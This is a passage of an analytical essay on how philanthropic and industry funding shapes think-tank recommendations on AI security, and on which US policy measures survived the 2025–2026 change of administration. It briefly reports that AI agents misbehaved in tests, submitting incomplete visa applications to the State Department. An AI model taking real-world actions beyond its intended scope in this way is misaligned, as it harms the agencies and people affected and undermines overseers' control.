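A recommendation can follow a person from one organization to another. SCSP, which Eric Schmidt founded, probably took its $32 billion figure from the 2021 commission, which he chaired. He later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and he also wrote the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with Zelikow, Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. Three of the six texts compared earlier therefore have an author from RAND, though only two have RAND's name on them.

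### How reports can agree without instructions

Reports can agree without anyone dictating their conclusions. A donor usually begins by choosing a subject. If it funds a centre on AI security, the centre will publish on that subject, and its experts are unlikely to conclude that governments can ignore it. Few donors would pay for a long study of why AGI needs no preparation. This may partly explain why none of the scenario sets includes a future in which AI matters little.

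Hiring narrows the range of views further, because think tanks want people who already know the field. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, made this point in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. Nevo said it was until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably dealt with it. This is a convincing innocent explanation of the links, but it also means that many of the experts learned the subject from one another. They presumably review one another's drafts too, so they will probably miss assumptions that everyone in the field shares, even if they catch mistakes in calculations.

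Authors also borrow from earlier work, as IFP and the SL5 Task Force did with RAND's security levels. If RAND set the levels in the wrong places, the later proposals have the same fault.

Finally, authors want officials to adopt their advice, so they tend to favour measures that an agency could start next year. Donors may reward this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, announced in its third year that its main funder had raised its support to more than $100 million. CSET called this a vote of confidence "both for the work that it has done and its policy outcomes". An analyst whose idea was correct but unwelcome to officials would do badly if judged on policy outcomes.

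### Who pays for the work

CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, also publishes records of the grants. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describe gifts that Matheny could spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records the largest CNAS grant before 2025. The source for the September 2025 gift to RAND is a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

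| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
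| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several initiatives, including a centre on China | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |
| CNAS | August 2017 | $260,000 | Technological risks and national security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk | Open Philanthropy |
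| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | 2025 | $8.3 million over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |

These gifts come to $42 million for RAND and about $14 million for CNAS. RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $469.7 million, according to its *How We're Funded*, so the two gifts it received in 2025 equal less than 3 per cent of a year's income. About half of the revenue came from the armed forces, other national security agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

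RAND's research on AGI depends on gifts far more than RAND as a whole does. The Perry World House collection lists eight donors behind it, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge and Longview. RAND also contributes income from its operations. Tallinn's fund gave about $1 million in 2025 to the RAND centre that then housed the AGI work, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

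CNAS relies on a wider mix of donors. In the year to September 2023, its top bracket of supporters, at $500,000 or more, included Open Philanthropy, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office. Google's charitable arm gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. CSET was also a donor, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached CNAS through CSET.

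Such institutions commonly take defence and company money. CSBA, a think tank on defence budgets and strategy, lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and several Pentagon offices among its contributors. CSIS's *Our Donors* divides its supporters into foundations, companies and governments. Such donors have their own interests. Contractors, for example, could expect to build secure government clusters and test ranges, and AI companies have reason to prefer voluntary tests to compulsory ones. CNAS takes money from AI companies, yet it wants officials to plan compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails.

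The Future of Life Institute funded the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable and was also a partner in it. The federation disclosed that the institute's head of AI and national security wrote one of the three background papers for a related event on AI and biology in June 2025. Participants who read a donor's paper before a discussion may reject its argument, but they are likely to begin with its questions. The federation states that the report's views are those of its authors.

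#### Did the money change the conclusions?

CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions, and RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Both statements could be true even if donors had a large effect on what CNAS and RAND study. The clearest case is model weights, which the 2021 commission's advice barely mentioned. Open Philanthropy then helped to fund the RAND centre that produced the report on weights, and other institutions were building on the report within two years.

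There is less evidence that the money changed conclusions. Funding for alignment research is among the least common recommendations, and it is absent from those in the CNAS text and both RAND texts. If Open Philanthropy were dictating recommendations, this one should be among the most common, since most of these grants came from its programme on risks from advanced AI. CNAS was also calling for technical recruits in 2019, three years before it received its first large grant for AI governance, although smaller grants had begun in 2017.

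A proper test would compare an institution's recommendations before and after a grant with those of similar institutions that didn't receive one. The results would still be hard to interpret, because donors choose institutions whose work they already like.

### Privately funded fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government offices or think tanks for one or two years. Open Philanthropy incubated it and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures.

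Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. Hosts have included Senate offices, the Defense Department, RAND and the Brookings Institution. Most fellows at the time earned a base salary of $105,000. A later advertisement on a Rutgers careers page lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, which would narrow the pay gap for some evaluators.

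A fellow may spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress. The same person could therefore help write a recommendation and, a few months later, advise a senator on whether to adopt it. This is not improper, and the senator gets someone who understands the proposal. But the senator's interest is then weaker evidence that the proposal has gained new supporters.

Zwetsloot had earlier helped launch CSET, where he led a team studying how government could get more AI specialists. So Open Philanthropy has funded research on the shortage, a programme to relieve it, and think tanks that recommend relieving it. Those links would help explain why government technical staff appear in all six texts. The shortage is still real, and Zwetsloot says that fellowships are too small to solve it and that government needs its own permanent expertise.

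The scheme seems to meet its own goals. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow found a placement and that all who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge is not neutral, since it was encouraging donors to give to Horizon and has funded RAND and CNAS. Horizon also makes grants, including $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

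Schmidt's philanthropy used a similar arrangement. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) cites a Politico report that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office who later became its chief of staff. Winters notes that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time.

### The Politico investigation and later accusations

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics told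 Politico that the network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks rather than on rules that would restrict companies now. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, though it is legal.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and that it refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. Like RAND's statement, this is a better answer to the charge that funders dictate positions than to the charge that people are selected for their views, because a programme for people who want to work on emerging technology will mostly attract people who think it important.

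In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been important influences on the AI executive order President Biden signed that October, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year. The two 2023 gifts in the table total $16 million. VentureBeat followed up on the story and noted that Matheny was also serving on the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board, and that his term was due to end that December.

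Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been involved in the order or known about it, though he thought their work might have indirectly influenced its non-security parts. He said the requirements on model weights had already appeared in companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, months before RAND published its report. He objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone", since RAND exists to advise policymakers. The dates support his point about the report, but they don't rule out influence through conversations, drafts or former colleagues.

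In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders instead of the public. He named Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added the case of Ben Buchanan. Matheny, CSET's first director, moved to the White House in 2021 and recruited Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

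Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he was in government, but the federal government reimbursed it each month. The Washington Examiner also accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

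The accusations come from different political directions and sometimes contradict one another. Politico's critics said the network distracted Congress from present harms, and Cruz said it served large AI companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) objected from the left that the network promoted an arms race. The accusations mostly concern licensing, export controls and attitudes to China. Weight security is the only one of the six measures that comes up much.

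### How many independent reports are there?

Averaging several reports' estimates of how useful a measure is cancels out many of their errors if the errors are unrelated. It won't remove errors from a mistaken assumption that the authors share, just as averaging the readings of ten thermometers on the same sunny wall still gives a temperature that is too high.

Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two reports, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If all the reports are equally accurate, the average of *n* of them has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single report. The average is therefore as precise as this number of independent reports:

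*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten reports with *r* = 0.5, the result is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Assumed *r* | Six reports count as | Ten reports count as | A hundred reports count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Even a modest correlation between reports greatly reduces the value of a long list of them. At *r* = 0.5, a list of any length counts as no more than two independent reports.

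These values of *r* are assumed. Measuring it would require checking, across many past recommendations whose merits later became clear, whether the same institutions were wrong together. Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate *r*, because independent authors who are all correct will also agree. The formula also treats every pair of reports alike, although two RAND studies presumably share more errors than a RAND study and a Canadian one.

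The calculation is most useful for deciding what to read next. If the errors in ten reports from one network are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the ten are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reports. Ten more from the same network would raise that to 1.9. One equally accurate report whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.8, if the reader gave it proper weight.

### Agreement from outside, disagreement within

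Such outsiders are hard to find. The British government is probably the best candidate on evaluation, because it has paid for a large testing institute with its own money. Paying for an institute is also stronger evidence of conviction than recommending one in a report. But the institute recruited senior staff from American AI companies and has developed a crisis game with RAND Europe, so its errors are unlikely to be wholly unrelated to theirs.

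Support from free-market institutes is useful evidence because they usually distrust new government programmes. The James Madison Institute, for example, supported sharing models with CAISI before release, as long as this stayed voluntary. Longterm Wiki lists the Foundation for American Innovation as a recipient of general support from Tallinn's fund, so it is less independent of the other groups than its politics suggest.

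Critics of claims about AGI can also share these donors. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a Princeton project to build a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research, led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AGI is imminent. Sceptics have good reason to want such a test because it could show that progress is slow. The grant suggests that support for better measurement extends beyond people who expect AGI soon. It also shows that Open Philanthropy will fund people who disagree with much of its network.

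The Perry World House collection, funded by RAND's usual donors, contains sharper disagreement. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so faster progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the problem, because companies and countries in a race neglect safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and thinks people may be overstating the worst cases. Mitre, one of the collection's editors, put a sudden decisive weapon first among his five problems.

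The donors evidently tolerate disagreement about how dangerous a race would be and whether AGI would upset nuclear deterrence. The six measures may recur because they make sense whichever side is right. But most of them also create work, data or influence for the people who recommend them, so analysts have little incentive to look for faults in the measures. If someone paid by these donors made a careful case against government evaluation or early access, that would be better evidence of independence than another report in favour.

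## What survived the 2025 change of US administration

On 20 January 2025, President Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. His administration then had to decide how much of the old policy to keep. If a government distrusted the institutions behind these reports but kept their measures anyway, that would be better evidence for the measures than another report, and the United States came fairly close to providing it.

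Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment. Something outside their control changes conditions for some people but not others, and they compare the two groups as if they had arranged the change. In London in 1854, for example, the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in neighbouring households that bought water from different companies, only one of which still drew it from a polluted stretch of the Thames.

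The American case is much weaker, because no one can observe what would have happened if Biden's party had stayed in power. Britain offers a partial comparison. It had the same government throughout 2025, yet in February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before the Americans dropped "safety" from the name of theirs. The American election therefore can't be the whole reason both governments dropped the word, although British ministers may have had the new US administration in mind.

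AI also improved a great deal while the new policy took shape, so some decisions may reflect better models rather than the change of administration. Some measures in Biden's policy also predated him. Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy had promised to hire technical staff faster, so keeping that measure was consistent with his earlier position.

### From revocation to replacement

Order 14110 had required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. It also called for a national security memorandum, which the White House issued in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute the main contact between the government and AI developers. It gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and required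 it to report to the president every year.

Trump revoked the order but, for more than 16 months, left alone the memorandum that was written to fulfil it. Many of the memorandum's deadlines therefore fell due in April 2025, after he had revoked the order.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and kept testing models. The AI Action Plan followed in July. As reproduced by AGORA, it says Order 14110 foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime", but it also gives CAISI a long list of jobs, including leading tests of frontier models for national security risks and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The plan justifies the security tests with an argument that Biden's officials could also have used, that because America leads in AI, dangers found in American models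 are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The White House called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The text of NSM-25 offers little support for the second charge. It asked for simpler purchasing rules so that companies with little contracting experience could compete and the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems.

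CAISI has a smaller role in the 2026 directives than in the Action Plan. NSPM-11 doesn't mention it and isn't addressed to the Commerce Department. Order 14409, signed three days earlier, had already given the main decision to the NSA's director. Evaluation survived, but much of the authority over it moved from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency.

#### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

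The administration announced an accord with six technology companies on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times), independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".

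On the same day, the White House announced Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. For now it covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and its programmes continued without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). New names, including CAISI's two, are evidently a poor guide to whether the work has changed.

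Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects of the force's report, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The force's charter allows it to be extended beyond 120 days. On 5 November the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton and protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

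Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### The six measures before and after

The table compares what official documents provided at three dates.

| Measure | Late 2024: Order 14110 and NSM-25 | July 2025: AI Action Plan | Late 2026: Order 14409, NSPM-11 and the Force |
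|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Faster hiring and clearances, and easier entry for foreign specialists | Recruitment of leading AI researchers, and loans of staff between agencies | Special hiring and pay powers, and a reserve of outside experts |
| Government compute | New facilities able to run frontier AI, and NAIRR for researchers | NAIRR, classified computing and priority use of commercial machines in an emergency | A plan for secure facilities and a test range |
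| Evaluation capacity | Unclassified tests by the AI Safety Institute, classified ones by the NSA and the Energy Department | Tests for national security risks, led by CAISI | Classified tests of hacking ability, with the NSA's director setting the threshold |
| Pre-release access | Voluntary tests before release | Partnership with developers, but no mention of access before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to partners |
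| Weight security | Reports from developers on how they protect weights, and more intelligence on threats | Help for developers against hackers and insiders, and standards for secure data centres | Partnerships with willing companies, including help with vetting staff |
| Alignment funding | Priority for research on AI safety and trustworthiness, including interpretability | A DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Priority for research on reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI |

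Five of the six measures appear at all three dates. The sixth, pre-release access, is missing from the Action Plan, although the 2024 agreements had already given the government some access and CAISI later tested unreleased models.

Entries that look similar can differ greatly in scope. NSM-25 called for tests covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that acts maliciously on its own. Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, covers only advanced cyber abilities. The Action Plan's broader list of dangers still applies to CAISI, but CAISI lost influence in 2026.

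#### Written, funded and carried out

Presidents can order a measure without funding it. Neither Order 14409 nor NSPM-11 specifies a funding amount, and both depend on money from Congress.

| Measure | Money by late 2026 | Work done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | No separate sum in either document | About 500 Tech Force recruits by mid-November, after a loss of more than 16,500 IT staff |
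| Government compute | $35 million over five years to run NAIRR, while both chambers of Congress rejected $1.2 billion for new supercomputers | Lux open to scientific users since November |
| Evaluation capacity | $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May |
| Pre-release access | Existing budgets | A framework that the White House completed but had not published by mid-October |
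| Weight security | No separate sum in either document | A draft NIST analysis of data centres, with company partnerships due by 3 October |
| Alignment funding | Offers of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | No active AI Forge projects in late August |

All six measures therefore still exist formally, but there is much less evidence of funding and work. Evaluation has the longest record of completed work, although the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The staff measure looks worst, because far more people have left than have been recruited.

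The gap between policy and implementation already existed under Biden, whose officials had only three months to carry out NSM-25 and no separate appropriation for it. Comparing the late-2024 memorandum with work done by late 2026 would therefore make the Trump administration look worse than it should.

### What the administration dropped

The parts of the old policy that disappeared are a rough comparison group for the six measures that survived. If the six survived because they are useful, the parts that disappeared should generally have been less useful.

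Developers' duty to report to the government ended when Order 14110 was revoked. Nobody replaced it for more than a year and a half, but the reported charter of the Super Intelligence Force includes examining whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The idea returned after AI agents misbehaved in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton cited the case to explain why mandatory reports were under consideration, saying that Americans want to know the government is policing AI.

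A duty to report incidents would be narrower than the duty in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell officials about a large model while they were still training it. An incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong. Even so, if the Force recommends compulsory incident reports, the administration will have moved back towards a duty that it once called onerous.

Civil-rights safeguards mostly changed rather than disappeared. NSM-25 called for voluntary tests to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, where appropriate. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risks. NSPM-11 still forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship by AI, but it no longer mentions discrimination. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails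 on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and tells agencies little about how to protect them. NSPM-11 also orders a governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, which could supply some of the missing detail.

NSPM-11 also ended the old limits on military use by cancelling the guidance attached to NSM-25. That guidance listed forbidden uses, such as using AI to take people out of the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. In its place, the White House makes commanders accountable for lawful use and orders a yearly review of the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons. A classified annex may contain further limits, but outsiders can't check.

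The word "safety" has almost disappeared from the main documents. Order 14110 had "Safe" in its title, and NSM-25 repeatedly refers to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", but neither Order 14409 nor NSPM-11 uses "safety". Safety research continued under different names, which suggests that the objection was partly to the word's political associations.

Support for admitting foreign specialists did not survive, though its loss has drawn less notice. NSM-25 made it a national security priority to let highly skilled noncitizens enter and work in the United States. The Action Plan and NSPM-11 both call for talent but do not mention visas. This weakens the staffing measure, since many of the world's best AI researchers are not American.

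Most of the measures the administration dropped imposed restrictions, either by requiring companies to file reports or by limiting how officials could use AI. The six that survived mostly expand what the government can do and leave companies free to refuse. Whether a measure imposed restrictions therefore predicts its survival about as well as its usefulness does.

The Action Plan did call for some binding measures. It said every institution with federal research funding should have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement rather than voluntary promises. It also called for new export controls on parts of chip-making machines. So the administration was willing to impose requirements where it saw a clear threat from terrorists or China, but it took longer to see such a threat in the developers' own models.

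### Rival explanations for survival

#### Usefulness

The best evidence that the recommendations are useful is that an administration with different aims found its own reasons to support the same measures. For example, it gave a military justification for interpretability research, which had previously been justified on safety grounds. However, the administration spent little on several of the measures and ignored CAISI's findings at least once, so it may have valued announcing some measures more than carrying them out.

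#### The same agencies and advisers

Some of the continuity comes from offices that kept working regardless of who was president. In October 2024, NSM-25 gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. In June 2026, Order 14409 gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the same kind of ability. Either the first task was unfinished or the second built on it. In both cases, the White House could draw on an existing office with a plan.

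Cybersecurity policy shows the same continuity. In 2025 Trump amended a Biden cybersecurity order through a new order whose title begins "Sustaining Select Efforts", and the Congressional Research Service places Order 14409 in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. But giving the NSA more authority was a choice, because inertia alone would have left evaluation mainly with the Commerce Department, where it already was.

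Advisers changed more than agencies did, though not completely. Condoleezza Rice, an external participant in the Super Intelligence Force, became director of the Hoover Institution in 2020, and Hoover published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* four years later. The report's ideas could have reached the Force through her, but this isn't evidence that she argued for them. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, runs the federal personnel agency and its Tech Force, so at least one member has a direct interest in hiring technologists.

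#### Submissions to the Action Plan

The White House asked for ideas before writing the plan and received more than 10,000 responses, so almost any recommendation in the plan would match at least one of them. A match with a think tank's proposal is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the details also match.

IFP's submission partly matches the plan. IFP asked for a secure cluster, and the plan calls for classified data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. IFP also asked for visas and green cards for AI researchers, which the plan left out. The administration seems to have treated such submissions as a list to choose from, which is consistent with Kingdon's account of policy windows. Think tanks' submissions may therefore explain how the plan describes a measure, but not why officials wanted it.

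#### The cyber alarm of spring 2026

Pre-release access was the only one of the six measures that the Action Plan left out. It returned in a June 2026 order, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, but only for cyber abilities. A one-page summary of the order by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites an article about Mythos and cybersecurity. Alarm about Mythos's abilities is very probably why pre-release access returned when it did.

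The other five measures had already survived by July 2025, nine months before the Mythos announcement, so the announcement can't be why they survived. At most it added urgency and funding. Without Mythos, the July 2025 plan might have remained the administration's main statement on evaluation, and CAISI might have continued testing unreleased models without a presidential order.

Companies' objections pushed toward a narrower executive order on AI, but it is unclear how much they changed it. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the version Trump had planned to sign in May, before technology executives complained. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts could be right if officials had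 already narrowed the draft that Politico obtained.

The alarm over Mythos also partly supports the case that early access is useful, since Mythos was the kind of event that early access is meant to catch. But officials who adopt a measure only after the danger appears are not treating it as robust, meaning worthwhile in most futures. If the government had judged early access robust, it would have included it in the 2025 plan, when nobody knew what was coming.

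### How much one change of government can show

Although it is only one case, the change of administration rules out the claim that the six measures merely expressed what Biden's allies wanted. If they had, most of them would have disappeared from official documents after January 2025, and they did not. It is also no longer plausible that the measures depend on a belief in AI catastrophe, since they remained under a president who has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

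The more often useless measures survive a change of government, the less a measure's survival should raise confidence in it. Suppose a useful measure has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a measure that only reflects an institution's agenda has a 70 per cent chance, because agencies seldom give up programmes. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of measure equally likely should then put the chance that a surviving measure is useful at 56 per cent, up slightly from 50. If a hostile government would keep only 30 per cent of the agenda-driven measures, the figure rises to 75 per cent.

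The survival rate of agenda-driven measures is unknown, but much of NSM-25 survived besides the six measures. Both administrations wanted faster permits for data centres, AI from a variety of suppliers and better intelligence about foreign AI. Because so much survived, the survival of any one item is less informative, and the lower figure of 56 per cent is probably more accurate. The six results are also not independent, because a few White House offices and the same agencies shaped all of them.

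The comparison group is also weak because its provisions were chosen for having been dropped by the administration, while the six measures were chosen because many reports recommend them. Comparing how many survived in each group would therefore prove nothing. A fairer test would list every task in NSM-25 in advance, have people who don't know the outcome rate how useful each one is, and then check which tasks remain in later documents.

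The new Democratic majorities in Congress, elected in November 2026, may provide a little more evidence of which recommendations have support in both parties. The White House will keep writing the orders, but a Congress with different priorities will decide whether to fund them. If it funds CAISI and the secure computing facilities while fighting the president on most other things, that would be stronger evidence of support for those two measures than their inclusion in another memorandum.
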